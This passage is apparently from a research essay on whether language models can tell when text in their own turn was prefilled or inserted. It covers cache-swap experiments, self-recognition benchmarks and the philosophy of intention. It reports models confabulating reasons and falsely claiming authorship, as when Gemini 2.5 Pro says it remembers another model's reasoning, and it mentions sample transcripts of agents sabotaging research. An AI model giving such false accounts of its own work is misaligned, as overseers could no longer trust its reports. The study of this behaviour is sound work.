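Lindsey proposes the comparison might take place in "concordance heads", attention heads that respond when two things fit together. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found these heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku by asking it yes-or-no questions, such as whether the color of a banana is yellow.

The researchers had expected the model to work out the color of a banana first and then check it against the stated color, but they found no clear evidence of this. Some attention heads responded directly to the match between "banana" and "yellow". Others, which they call discordance heads, responded to the clash between "banana" and "red". When the researchers strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of these discordance heads, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

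The same heads helped to check sums. When asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, the model seemed to detect that 18 and 23 are five apart, without first computing the total. Kamath and colleagues compare this to how a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 at a glance because the number is far too large.

To see what drives such a head, they split its attention score into contributions from pairs of features:

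score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ wᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the position that sends the query, bⱼ is the strength of feature j at the position that supplies the key, and wᵢⱼ is the head's response to that pair. (The formula leaves out constant and error terms.)

In Lindsey's proposal, the query represents the word in the reply and the key represents what the model had been about to say. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the query contains "bread" at strength 1 and the key contains "clock" at strength 2. The head responds to the pair bread and clock with −1, so the score is 1 × 2 × (−1) = −2. An injection then adds "bread" to the key at strength 3. If the head responds to the pair bread and bread with +2, the score rises to −2 + 1 × 3 × 2 = 4, and the head registers a match.

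The sum is the same wherever the key is. The key could belong to the last token before the reply, where "bread" would be part of a prediction, or to the word "clock" in the sentence, where "bread" would be part of how the model understood the text. Kamath and colleagues' examples are closer to the second case, since the key came from "banana" and not from a stored answer "yellow". Concordance heads would therefore explain how a model checks a word, but they wouldn't show that it recalls an intention. Nobody has traced such heads in the bread experiment.

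### A judgment made on reading the word

A third possibility is that the model computes how well "bread" fits as soon as it processes the word, stores the result, and retrieves it when asked. It would then be using an earlier state, but one formed after the word appeared.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found something similar in how models state their confidence in an answer. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the answer it had given earlier, then asked it to rate its confidence. They wanted to know whether the model computes the rating only when it has to state it, or has already computed it by the end of the answer.

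Their tests focused on the line break right after the answer. The model processes this token before it reaches the final colon, where it gives the rating. Adding a "high confidence" direction at the line break raised the rating, and adding a "low confidence" direction lowered it. This worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon. The researchers also copied the line break's activations from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

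They then blocked attention between chosen positions. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking it to an irrelevant token. With a short prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed up to about 21%. The rating therefore came mostly from a stored evaluation, not from evaluating the answer again.

Kumaran and colleagues also steered, restored and disrupted the activations at the token just before the answer, where the model predicts the answer's first word. None of these interventions affected the rating. The model had stored an evaluation of its answer, but its rating did not rely on the state that had produced the answer.

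If Opus 4.1 judges prefilled words in a similar way, that could explain the timing of the bread effect. An injection into the sentence would change how well "bread" seems to fit when the model processes the word. An injection into the question would come too late, because the model would already have stored its judgment. Lindsey's control would then come out the same even if the model never consulted a prediction from before the word. This is only a rival explanation, because the result it draws on concerns confidence rather than authorship and comes from models other than Claude.

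### Tests that would separate the accounts

The simplest test would add a vector only at the last token before the reply. In the invented example, adding a "bread" vector there might raise the stored prediction to 30%, while a prediction based on the sentence alone would still be 0.01%. A model that consults its stored prediction would then accept the word, while one that works the answer out again from the sentence would reject it. Lindsey's vectors suit this position because they come from the corresponding token in requests to talk about a word.

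Acceptance would still not be decisive, because a model judging afresh might treat the altered token as one more piece of context. A stronger design would run the conversation twice, once with "bread" injected into the sentence and once without. The text is identical, so the two caches line up entry by entry. After the model has processed the prefilled word in the injected run, the experimenter replaces some entries with those from the ordinary run and then asks the question. In their pure forms, the three accounts predict these verdicts:

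| Entries replaced with ordinary ones | Consults its stored prediction | Judges afresh from the sentence | Retrieves its judgment of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| The sentence | accepts | disowns | accepts |
| The last token before the reply | disowns | accepts | accepts |
| The prefilled word and the markers after it | accepts | accepts | disowns |

Real results would be less clear-cut, because a model may combine several routes and may hold copies of the same information at other positions. For example, Kumaran and colleagues found that with a longer prompt, cutting the final colon off from the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information also passed through some of the hundred or more tokens in between. The size of each effect would then matter more than whether the verdict flipped.

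Another approach is to remove the text from which a model could work out the answer. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) alters a model's computation, lets it finish a task and then asks it to reflect. One variant removes the task and the model's output from the context, so the model cannot answer by reading its own text. In the bread experiment, removing the whole exchange would also remove the stored prediction, so the mask would have to hide the sentence but leave the last token before the reply.

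### Less uncertainty about its own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, come closer to testing these accounts. They begin with a sign of self-recognition that requires no question, namely how uncertain a model is about the next token. They measure this as entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and p is the probability of each. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 nats. If one token has a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.06 nats.

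Five post-trained models from different companies, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, answered the same 20 questions, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of any other model. Because this held for all five, one model writing unusually predictable text can't explain it. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same entropy on text from the post-trained Llama as on text from other models.

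The effect grew with model size, from close to zero at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion. In OLMo 3 32B, it was essentially absent after pretraining. Training on example answers produced it, but only for text in the assistant's turn. After DPO, it also appeared for text in the user's turn and text without chat markers. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then widened the gap. Neither training on example answers nor DPO trains a model on text it is currently producing, so a model apparently does not need that kind of practice to treat its own text differently.

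Part of the explanation is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the token that actually came next:

S = −ln p(token)

A token with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6. G. and Lindsey held a context fixed, added one more token of varying surprise and measured how the entropy changed. The results roughly followed a straight line:

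(H′ − H) ÷ H ≈ a(S − H) ÷ H + β

H is the entropy before the token and H′ the entropy after it. The slope a was similar in all the conditions tested, so a more surprising token left the model less certain about what would follow. In chats, β was clearly negative, which means entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Outside chats, β was close to zero.

The researchers also found directions in Llama's activations that track surprise. Moving the activations toward high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and moving them toward low surprise reduced it, so the surprise signal affects what the model does. Moving the activations along directions that track entropy itself had hardly any effect.

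A signal that compares each token with what the model had expected seems to be what a model would need to notice that "bread" was not its own word. Even if a model has such a signal, we would not know how it makes the comparison. Lindsey notes that a model could estimate a token's likelihood from scratch at the token's own position, without retrieving its earlier prediction.

### A topic settled before the first word

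G. and Lindsey next looked for plans that cover more than one token. They wrote eight pairs of requests, in which one request left the topic open, such as "Think of a food", and the other named a specific topic, such as haggis. They sampled 50 answers to each open request. In all eight pairs, the post-trained Llama gave its most common topic more often than the pretrained model did, and it named fewer different topics overall.

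They describe this as the model committing to a topic before its first word. In Shkolnikov's terms it is a strong preference, since some answers were still different. But a model that nearly always picks the same food has a much more definite plan to depart from than one whose secret number could be anything from 1 to 10.

To test such departures, the researchers took the opening words that Llama had written for the specific request, such as "Haggis is", and prefilled them after both the specific and the open request. In every pair, the post-trained model was less certain in the rest of its answer when the words followed the open request, where they presumably clashed with its preferred topic. The pretrained model was more certain after the open request, perhaps because the prefill narrowed an otherwise open choice.

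The result is consistent with the prefill violating a plan, but the two conditions use different requests. Asking for a description of haggis may make the answer more predictable whether or not the model has a plan. A closer comparison would use the open request in both conditions, prefilling the model's favorite food in one and a different food in the other.

### Changing the request after the answer

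Finally, G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B to say explicitly whether its answer had been prefilled. In the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, they told the model that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. The model had to answer the question, analyze its answer for signs of a prefill and end with a verdict.

The researchers then replaced the cached keys and values for one request with those for the other, which they could do because the paired requests had the same number of tokens. They could make this swap as late as the start of the model's analysis, which left the cache for the answer untouched.

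In one test, Llama answered an open request without a prefill and correctly reported none. When the researchers replaced the cached request with the specific one, the model said its answer had been prefilled. This worked for all eight pairs, though the best moment for the replacement varied. In the other test, the researchers prefilled an answer about haggis after the open request, and the model reported a prefill. When they replaced the open request with the one for haggis, the model no longer did so. In the five pairs where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability that the model would answer "prefilled" started between 56% and 99%. After the replacement, it fell below 1% in four pairs and to 16% in the fifth. A general disturbance cannot explain both results, because the same kind of replacement made the model report a prefill in one test and stop reporting one in the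 other.

At each layer, the researchers calculated how the replacement changed attention's output, and split that change into a part along the surprise and entropy directions and a remainder. Adding only the remainder had the full effect on the verdict, while adding only the first part had none, so the surprise signal was not responsible. Llama therefore has one process that registers surprising text and adjusts its certainty as it goes along, and another that produces the verdict. G. and Lindsey conclude that the second process runs only when needed, just before the verdict.

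This counts against a stored judgment, at least for Llama in this task. The cache still held whatever the model had registered while processing the haggis answer, yet changing the request was enough to stop the model from treating the answer as suspect. The result also bears on the ambiguity in step 4. If Claude works the same way, a "bread" vector could make it accept the word even if the experimenter added the vector to the sentence's cache entries after the model had processed "bread". The effect would depend on where the concept is, not when it was added. Lindsey's control in the question did not test this.

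G. and Lindsey interpret the result as a comparison between the answer and an intention stored at the user's tokens. But the replacement covered the whole request, so from then on the cache held the same entries for the user's message as if the user had asked about haggis. A model with no stored intention could check whether the answer fits the request, and it would also stop saying that an answer about haggis was prefilled. If the request is about haggis and the answer is about some other food, the model would have good reason to suspect a prefill. The replacement changes both the intention and the apparent question, just as Lindsey's injection changes both the prediction and the reading of the sentence.

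Llama also writes an analysis before giving its verdict. In one example, it justified the verdict by calling its opening "a bit more poetic than my usual tone", which any reader could have judged from the text. The altered cache may change this analysis, which then changes the verdict. That would fail Lindsey's criterion of internality. The 20-token answers in the bread experiment are more likely to meet it.

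The evidence that models recall intentions is therefore weaker than the evidence that they form them. There is good evidence that Llama prefers a topic before it starts writing, and a prefill that departs from that topic probably makes the model less certain. When the model says whether someone else wrote its opening words, it compares them with information at the user's tokens, but that information could be the request itself rather than an earlier intention.

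Varying the plan while keeping the request the same is difficult. Two runs of "Think of a food" may end in different foods, but the cache for the request is the same in both because the text is the same, so ordinary runs can't supply different plans for the same words. An experimenter would have to create a different plan artificially, for example by injecting "haggis" only at the last token before the reply, and then check whether the model still treated an answer about haggis as someone else's.

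## Recognising inserted text in whole answers and conversations

A single odd word can be judged on little except how badly it fits. A whole inserted answer also has a style, an opinion and a format, and any of these can reveal the insertion to the model or to anyone else reading the conversation. When G. and Lindsey swapped cached entries, the model's verdict changed although the answer it was judging did not, so the verdict depended on more than the visible text. Studies of longer insertions change only the text, so a correct verdict in them is evidence of access to an earlier state only if an outside reader could not have reached the same verdict.

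A reader who has only the transcript can notice a contradiction or a sudden change of tone. To notice that a paragraph doesn't sound like Claude, the reader must also know how Claude writes, which they could learn from samples of its writing. A model learns its own style in training, so it can recognise text in a different style without any record of what it was about to write.

### Recognizing one's own writing

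Researchers first studied whether models could recognise their own text outside the original conversation. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could recognise its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery later found a direction in the activations of a small Llama model that, according to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), could make the model claim or deny writing a text. In such tests, the text appears in a new prompt, and the model's cache holds nothing from when it wrote the text. *AwarenessBench* (2026) therefore calls the task "amnesic authorship attribution".

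Raw accuracy can be misleading here. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models judge texts written by all ten, so a model that always denies authorship is right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of own texts claimed + share of other texts disowned)

*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested whether five commercial models could recognise their own code. When the models saw one piece of code at a time, their balanced accuracy was only 49–58%, where always giving the same answer scores 50%. When they had to pick their own code from a pair, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 83.9% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 but only 31.5% against GPT-5. Most of the models tended to claim the longer, better-documented solution, whoever had written it, and always choosing the longer one could have matched most of their verdicts. After the researchers removed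 comments and standardised the names and formatting, ten of the twelve results they retested fell to chance.

### An opinion the model does not hold

Wang and colleagues inserted text into a conversation, where the cache still holds the model's state from just before the insertion. They used 1,527 harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters, so that a model could not reject a passage simply as objectionable. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it chose the same option in all seven rewordings. Eight models had enough stable preferences: Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3.

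The inserted text was a piece of reasoning, the opening of an answer or a complete earlier turn, and it argued for or against the model's usual choice. After the model continued, the researchers told it that someone might have tampered with its earlier text. It had to answer immediately with "me" if all the text was its own, or "not me" if some of it was inserted.

When the inserted text argued against its preference, Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 34% of the reasoning passages, 35% of the openings and 9% of the complete turns. It never gave this answer for its own unaltered text. Sonnet 4.5 detected more insertions, including 89% of the reasoning passages and 66% of the openings, with false alarms on up to 4% of its own text. Gemini 3 Flash gave false alarms on 7.9% of its own reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek almost never detected an insertion.

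Opus 4.5 noticed inserted text least when it was a complete turn, the case closest to the "bread" experiment. It was apparently much more likely to accept a plausible paragraph in favor of blockbusters than an unrelated word, though the question was also different.

The researchers separately recorded whether the model went back to its usual choice. With complete turns, Opus 4.5 went back to it without reporting an insertion in 28% of trials, and reported an insertion without going back in 4%. A model that returns to indie games may be answering the follow-up question from scratch, so the return does not show that it recognized the earlier answer as someone else's.

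### Style counts for more than disagreement

If a model compared the inserted text with a stored prediction of its own choice, text arguing for the other option should stand out. For Opus 4.5, such text raised the odds of a "not me" answer by a factor of only 1.7. Having another model rephrase the text while keeping its arguments and conclusion raised them by a factor of 4.7. (Odds are p ÷ (1 − p), so a factor of 4.7 would turn a detection rate of 35% into about 72%.) For Haiku 4.5, rephrasing raised the odds almost 23-fold. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, which responded to the opinion but not to the rephrasing.

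Wang and colleagues also made the insertions harder to spot by giving the writer of the insertions five of the model's real answers to imitate. Opus 4.5 then flagged only 6% of the reasoning passages as not its own, and none of the openings or complete turns. Sonnet 4.5's rate for reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. The inserted text still argued for an option that the model had rejected seven times out of seven, so it should have conflicted with a stored choice as much as before.

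Another result supports the same conclusion. The researchers brought back questions on which Opus 4.5 had been less consistent. The model returned to its usual choice more often when its preference was more consistent, but it was no more likely to say that the text was inserted. If it were comparing the text with a stored choice, both should have become more common as consistency increased.

These results are compatible with some uses of an earlier state. For example, a good imitation could also match a stored prediction of wording or tone. But a reader familiar with Opus's style could plausibly have given the same verdicts, and the study has no outside reader for comparison.

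A model doesn't need such familiarity to recognise the most extreme versions, which were rewritten in pirate dialect, in capitals or in a cutesy internet style full of "uwu". Opus 4.5 disowned 88–93% of the passages in each style. Gemma disowned 1% of the passages in capitals but 95.7% of the cutesy ones, and DeepSeek disowned no more than 7.5% of any kind. DeepSeek's failure to disown an opinion on games written in pirate dialect can't be due to a lack of evidence in the transcript.

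### The reasons Opus gives

Opus 4.5 did much better when it could reason before answering. In one comparison, its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning rose from 72% to 96%. The researchers used another model to classify the reasons Opus 4.5 gave in 2,322 of its correct detections.

In 97% of its explanations for reasoning passages, Opus cited an odd structure, mostly the visible tag that marks text as thinking. For openings, it cited a voice unlike its own in 76.6% of explanations. For complete turns, it cited the voice in 68.5% and a contradiction in 50.2%, often between the inserted turn and the answer it gave afterwards. Anyone reading the transcript could find the tag or the contradiction, and someone who knew Opus's writing could judge the voice.

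Opus's explanations may not describe what produced its verdicts. The untampered reasoning that Wang and colleagues print has the same tag, and a balanced accuracy of 96% means that Opus wrongly flagged at most 8% of such text. Opus therefore cannot have identified the inserted passages by the tag alone. In another case, Opus disowned a preference for chewy gummies, saying it has no taste experiences, but in an untampered answer it had preferred a ceramic mug partly for how it feels in the hands.

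Disowning a statement as a mistake also differs from recognizing that someone else wrote it. On 331 questions about ethics and an AI's own goals, Opus returned to its normal answer after 86.8% of the inserted reasoning passages, compared with 48.7% for the harmless choices. But its balanced accuracy at recognizing insertions was lower, at 52.7% compared with 67.2%. After an inserted turn called it immoral to wake a niece for school, Opus reversed the verdict and blamed its "first response" for "overthinking it". In the bread experiment, a reply like this would have counted as disowning the word.

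### Long transcripts

Longer transcripts contain more cues unrelated to authorship. Wang and colleagues tested whether six models could recognise their own transcripts of coding sessions, other agent tasks and ordinary chats. Opus 4.5 could often tell its own coding sessions from other models' but did little better than chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

Some models were more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process," though it had no such process to remember. A reader who assumed that good work was Gemini's would have made the same mistake.

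In other transcripts, the testing software had accidentally left tags in GPT-5.2's messages. The software's transcript viewer did not show them, but the models received them in the text. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited these tags as its reason for disowning a message. A reader given the full text could have used the same evidence.

The researchers also showed Opus 4.5 transcripts of AI agents doing things such as sabotaging research, and it denied writing 88% of them. They had no comparable transcripts that Opus had written itself, so they could not measure how often it would wrongly deny writing its own. The conduct was so out of character that a reader who knew how Claude usually behaves might have reached the same verdict.

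To compare models on the same material, the researchers took 198 existing conversations and replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source. Fourteen models then rated how likely it was that someone had inserted the turn. Opus 4.6 did best, rating a randomly chosen replacement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Mini did worse than guessing. None of the models had written the original turns, so they could base their ratings only on the text.

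When the researchers only asked the models to continue these conversations, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar result after a single word was substituted in a model's output. The 19 models tested remarked that the word was out of place in 1% to 46% of replies, but almost never said that someone had substituted it. Some replies called it a typo or a playful choice of the model's own. The substitution raised surprise and entropy in all 19 models, but the model with the largest rise was not the one that commented most. A reader could also have spotted the odd word, so the comments alone are not evidence that the models had access to that internal signal.

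### Harmful answers and unrelated ones

When a prefill is harmful, its content is another cue that the text was inserted. Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models with such prefills. In cases where the prefill changed whether the model refused, the models claimed on average to have intended 25.3% of the answers, with rates ranging from 5.9% for Qwen3-4B to 77.1% for Gemma 3 4B. A low rate does not necessarily mean that a model recognised the insertion, since Qwen3-4B also claimed to have intended only 14.2% of its ordinary answers.

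Qwen3-32B claimed 50.4% of the prefilled answers in this group as its own. Without the prefill, it would have refused most of these requests, so its state just before the reply presumably favored a refusal. If it consulted that state when asked what it had meant, the state often did not determine what it said.

As a control for the role of content, the researchers replaced the harmful opening with a harmless one of the same length about an unrelated topic, such as photosynthesis or the printing press. The table shows the share of answers that each model claimed as intended, across all requests.

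| Model | Ordinary answer | Harmful prefill | Unrelated harmless prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2% | 28.5% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 40.6% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.9% | 42.1% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.5% | 27.4% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.5% | 35.4% | 14.2% |

The two Qwen models claimed the unrelated answers as often as their own. A model that checked the opening against what it had been about to say should have disowned many of the unrelated ones. However, the models continued the inserted text, so they may have been claiming the continuation. The Gemma models disowned the unrelated answers more often, but they could have told from the text alone that a passage on photosynthesis did not address the request.

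The effect of removing the refusal direction is also consistent with the models judging answers by their content. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, the gap between prefilled and ordinary answers closed mainly because the models claimed about 32 percentage points more of the prefilled answers as their own. But the edit also made these models more willing to give harmful answers without a prefill. This made the two kinds of answer more alike, so an outside reader would also have found them harder to tell apart by content.

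To explain their verdicts, Llama models most often cited their policies, and Gemma models most often cited a failure of their safety protocols. Someone reading the answer could have given either explanation. Qwen models usually said only that they had not intended the answer, which does not indicate how they reached that verdict.

### How the question changes the answer

Asking a model whether it intended an answer encourages it to admit a mistake, while a question about tampering lets it blame someone else. Nguyen and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B distinguished prefilled answers from ordinary ones with either question, whereas the larger Qwen models almost always denied tampering. The researchers also told five models to act gullible and insecure. The Qwen models in this group still denied tampering at least 99.9% of the time, but no longer distinguished the two kinds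 of answer when asked about intention.

Wording mattered in the Claude and GPT models too. These are their balanced accuracies on coding sessions when Wang and colleagues asked in four ways:

| Model | Written by you or inserted? | Did you write every word? | Tampering mentioned, reasoning first | Tampering explained, with signs to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 54% | 52% | 77% |
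| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 53% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 77% | 81% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 42% | 55% | 58% |

No wording was best for all four models, and reasoning first hurt Opus 4.5 here, although it had helped with the harmless choices. The question comes after the session, so the cache for the session is the same under every wording. A model that answers "me" may therefore have the evidence but not use it. Even the best scores don't prove that a model accessed an earlier state, because the fourth wording lists signs that a reader could look for, such as an unfamiliar voice.

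### Training on one question

Nguyen and colleagues also trained nine of the models, using three methods, to claim their ordinary answers and disown the prefilled ones when asked about intention. They then tested the models on harmful requests from a benchmark left out of the training. In all six models with at least 8 billion parameters, every method widened the gap between how often the model claimed its ordinary answers and how often it claimed prefilled ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap grew from 20.7 percentage points to between 63 and 67.

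Most of that gain came from ordinary answers. Llama claimed 39.9% of them before training and 71–80% afterwards, while the share of prefilled answers it claimed fell from 19.2% to 4–16%.

The models did not improve on the question about tampering. Llama's gap shrank from 12.7 points to at most 5.3, and Gemma 3 12B's shrank from 21.2 to between 13 and 16. If training had taught the models to recognize inserted text, they should have improved on both questions. They may instead have learned to say that they meant their refusals and did not mean harmful answers, a rule a reader could apply using only the transcript.

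## Intention, authorship and knowledge without observation

Claude Opus 4.1 checks the word "bread" against something before it answers, whether it consults a stored prediction or works the answer out again. People don't usually seem to check anything when someone asks whether they meant to say a word. If a colleague asks whether you meant to say "Tuesday", you can normally answer without comparing the word with what you remember thinking just before.

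In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. Another of her examples of knowledge without observation is the position of your limbs. You usually know that your knee is bent without looking or relying on a tingle in the knee as a sign. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* (Teichman, 2022) traces this example to Anscombe's mentor, Ludwig Wittgenstein, and finds two conditions in it. The first is that you can say how your limbs are positioned with an authority nobody else has and without any grounds, so it makes no sense to ask how you know. The second is that you can be wrong, which is why Anscombe calls it knowledge. She does not call your awareness of where a pain is knowledge, because nothing would count as merely thinking that you know where it hurts.

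When people say what they are doing, the mistake can lie in the action rather than the statement. Anscombe imagines someone who says "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. In her words, "the mistake is not one of judgment but of performance".

She also compares a shopper's list with the list a detective makes while following the shopper. If "rice" is on both lists but the basket contains bread, the shopper has to correct the basket, whereas the detective has to correct the list. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* calls this a difference in direction of fit. An intention is like the shopper's list because it sets a standard that the action has to meet.

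Philosophers dispute how far this knowledge extends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes Donald Davidson's example of a man making ten carbon copies as he writes, who may be doing so intentionally without knowing whether all ten are coming out. Paul Grice thought that people infer what they are doing from the condition of their will and what they know about their abilities. *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* defends Anscombe's idea that agents have a special practical kind of knowledge, but denies that they always know without observation what they are intentionally doing. If these critics are right, someone might fail to recognize an action they intended, and a model that consulted an earlier intention would be more like a person than Anscombe's account suggests.

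### What "I didn't mean to say that" would require

A model that checked "bread" against its stored prediction would know its earlier intention by a kind of inner sense. This could satisfy Lindsey's criteria of grounding and internality. But it would still be observation in Anscombe's terms if the model used the stored prediction as evidence, as someone might use a tingle in the knee to tell that their leg is bent.

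Sydney Shoemaker also objected to treating mental states as things we observe. According to Zakharova's *Missing the Subject*, he thought that being in a mental state directly produces the belief that one is in it, provided one has concepts of that state and of oneself.

Finding the mechanism would not show whether a model knows its intention by observation. Your knowledge that your knee is bent depends on signals from your body, but you don't use those signals as evidence. An attention head that compares "bread" with an earlier prediction could be part of knowledge by observation or knowledge without it. Teichman describes a test, which is whether it makes sense to ask "How do you know?", but this is hard to apply to a model that will offer grounds for almost anything when asked.

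The question is in the past tense, which adds a further requirement. Anscombe's examples concern what someone is doing now, and Teichman sets past-tense questions aside because they bring in memory. To know in Anscombe's sense that it had not meant to say "bread", a model would need to have known what it was saying while it replied and to have kept that knowledge until it was asked, but with a prefill the model was not saying anything.

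A shopper who finds bread in the basket that isn't on the shopping list is in a similar position. The list shows that the shopper didn't intend to buy bread, but not whether the shopper took it by mistake or a stranger dropped it in. Knowing what you intended can therefore support "I didn't mean to say that" without supporting "it was an accident" or "someone else wrote it". This may partly explain why some of the Qwen models tested by Nguyen and colleagues disowned prefilled answers but denied that anyone had tampered with them.

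Anscombe holds that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, the sense that asks for a reason for acting rather than for evidence or a mere cause. People can reject the question by saying that they did not know they were doing the thing. Opus's answer that "bread" was an accident rejects the question in much the same way, while its explanation of why bread came to mind accepts the question, although the explanation is invented.

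Lindsey's task makes intention especially hard to find, because it asks for whatever word comes to mind. Anscombe notes that one action can have many descriptions, and that the agent may know it under only some of them. A person who answers "bread" means to answer the question, but may not have meant to say "bread" specifically. Asked why they said it, they could reply "For no particular reason", which Anscombe accepts as an answer. Prefilling would be more revealing where the word serves a purpose, such as completing a rhyme or naming an item in an order, because a substituted word would defeat that purpose.

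### Is a predicted word an intention?

Lindsey calls the model's cached predictions "intentions" because the program picks the Assistant's words from them. Direction of fit helps explain the appeal of this term. If a model in pretraining predicts "rice" and the document continues with "bread", training adjusts the model so that its predictions fit the document better, which makes the prediction like the detective's list. When the model writes an answer, the program picks a word from the prediction and adds it to the text, so the text comes to fit the prediction, as the basket comes to fit the shopper's list.

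David Velleman's theory would bring prediction even closer to intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Velleman once defined an intention as an expectation that fulfils itself, is motivated by a desire for its fulfilment, and represents itself as an expectation of this kind. A prediction in the assistant's turn tends to fulfil itself, but the prefill experiments provide no evidence that the model wants the prediction to come true or represents it as self-fulfilling.

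Michael Bratman raised a problem for Velleman that is even harder to avoid with language models. You can expect to trip over a step or mispronounce a word without intending to. If people had a general tendency to do what they expect, these expectations would move them just as intentions do. In a language model, predicted errors do have this effect. If a model gives a wrong digit a probability of 30% in a multiplication, the program will pick it about three times in ten. The wrong digit comes from the prediction just as a right one would, but that is a poor reason to say the model meant to get the answer wrong.

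The random choice of tokens also weakens the link between prediction and word. Suppose a model gives "rice" a probability of 60%, "pasta" 39% and "bread" 1%. The program may pick "bread" without anyone interfering, and the word would then be the model's own output. Comparing it with the earlier prediction would give much the same result as for a prefilled "bread", so the comparison can show that a word was unlikely but not who supplied it.

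#### Commitment and means to an end

Bratman's own theory requires more of an intention. On his view, intentions control what people do, and people tend to keep them without reconsidering and use them to plan further steps. Someone who intends to bake on Saturday may buy flour on Friday and turn down an invitation that would interfere. A prediction of one word is no longer needed once the program picks a token, so it leaves little to stick to or plan around.

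*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) applies this line of thought to chatbots by contrasting them with agents who commit themselves to certain actions and outcomes. On its account, chatbots use methods based on reinforcement learning to turn a model of reward into approximately optimal choices. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because a system trained on reward could learn to form plans and keep to them if that earned more reward. Whether a given model does this is an empirical question.

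Some evidence suggests that language models plan beyond the next word. The Llama model that G. and Lindsey studied favored particular topics before it began to write. In 2025, Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, represented possible rhymes before it started the second line, then wrote the line to lead up to one of them. The earlier words in that line are, in a modest sense, a means to an end, because the model chooses them partly so that the line can finish with the rhyme.

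Evidence that models keep to their plans is weaker. When Gurnee and colleagues prefilled an option that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rejected, the model usually argued for it, and an intention in Bratman's sense should be harder to change.

#### Reasons

Anscombe distinguishes intentions from forecasts by what would justify them. "I am going to sneeze" and "I am going to apologize" are both about the future, but you would support the first with evidence, such as a tickle in your nose, and the second with a reason for apologizing. Her definition of prediction covers both, so calling a model's state a prediction leaves open whether it is also an intention.

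In pretraining, a word becomes probable on the evidence of similar texts. In the assistant's turn, one could also say that the model writes "rice" because the user asked for a side dish. It is hard to show that this is the model's reason for writing the word and not just a description that fits. A model's own explanation is weak evidence, since Opus also explained a word that an experimenter had chosen.

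A related dispute is over how much a speaker must intend for words to have meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) discusses Mandelkern and Linzen's suggestion that speakers may need only a "lightweight" intention to be part of a linguistic community. Many speakers could not put such an intention into words, and Mandelkern and Linzen see no clear argument that language models cannot have one. The paper replies that intentions can be implicit, but speakers often need specific ones, for example to settle what an ambiguous word refers to.

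The question "Did you mean to say that?" is also about a specific intention. A general intention to speak English or answer the user would be the same whether the reply was "rice" or "bread", so a model could not detect a prefill by consulting it.

Anscombe would object to searching for an intention in the cache. She denies that calling an action intentional adds any feature to it at the time it happens, and she regards an introspective explanation of intention as useless. Most later philosophers, following Davidson, have treated intention as a mental state, and Lindsey's proposal fits that tradition better. Even on that view, the evidence supports only part of what an intention requires. A state that makes a word more likely usually helps to produce it, but an intention also involves commitment and reasons, which require more than a high probability.

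### When people claim what they did not do

Having an intention is not enough to make someone the author of what follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who intends to skip breakfast and then misses it because they forget about it. The intention is fulfilled, but the person does not skip breakfast intentionally. Similarly, even if the injection had given Opus a real intention to say "bread", the prefilled word would not have come from that intention. Opus might be right that it had been inclined to say "bread" and still be wrong that it had said it.

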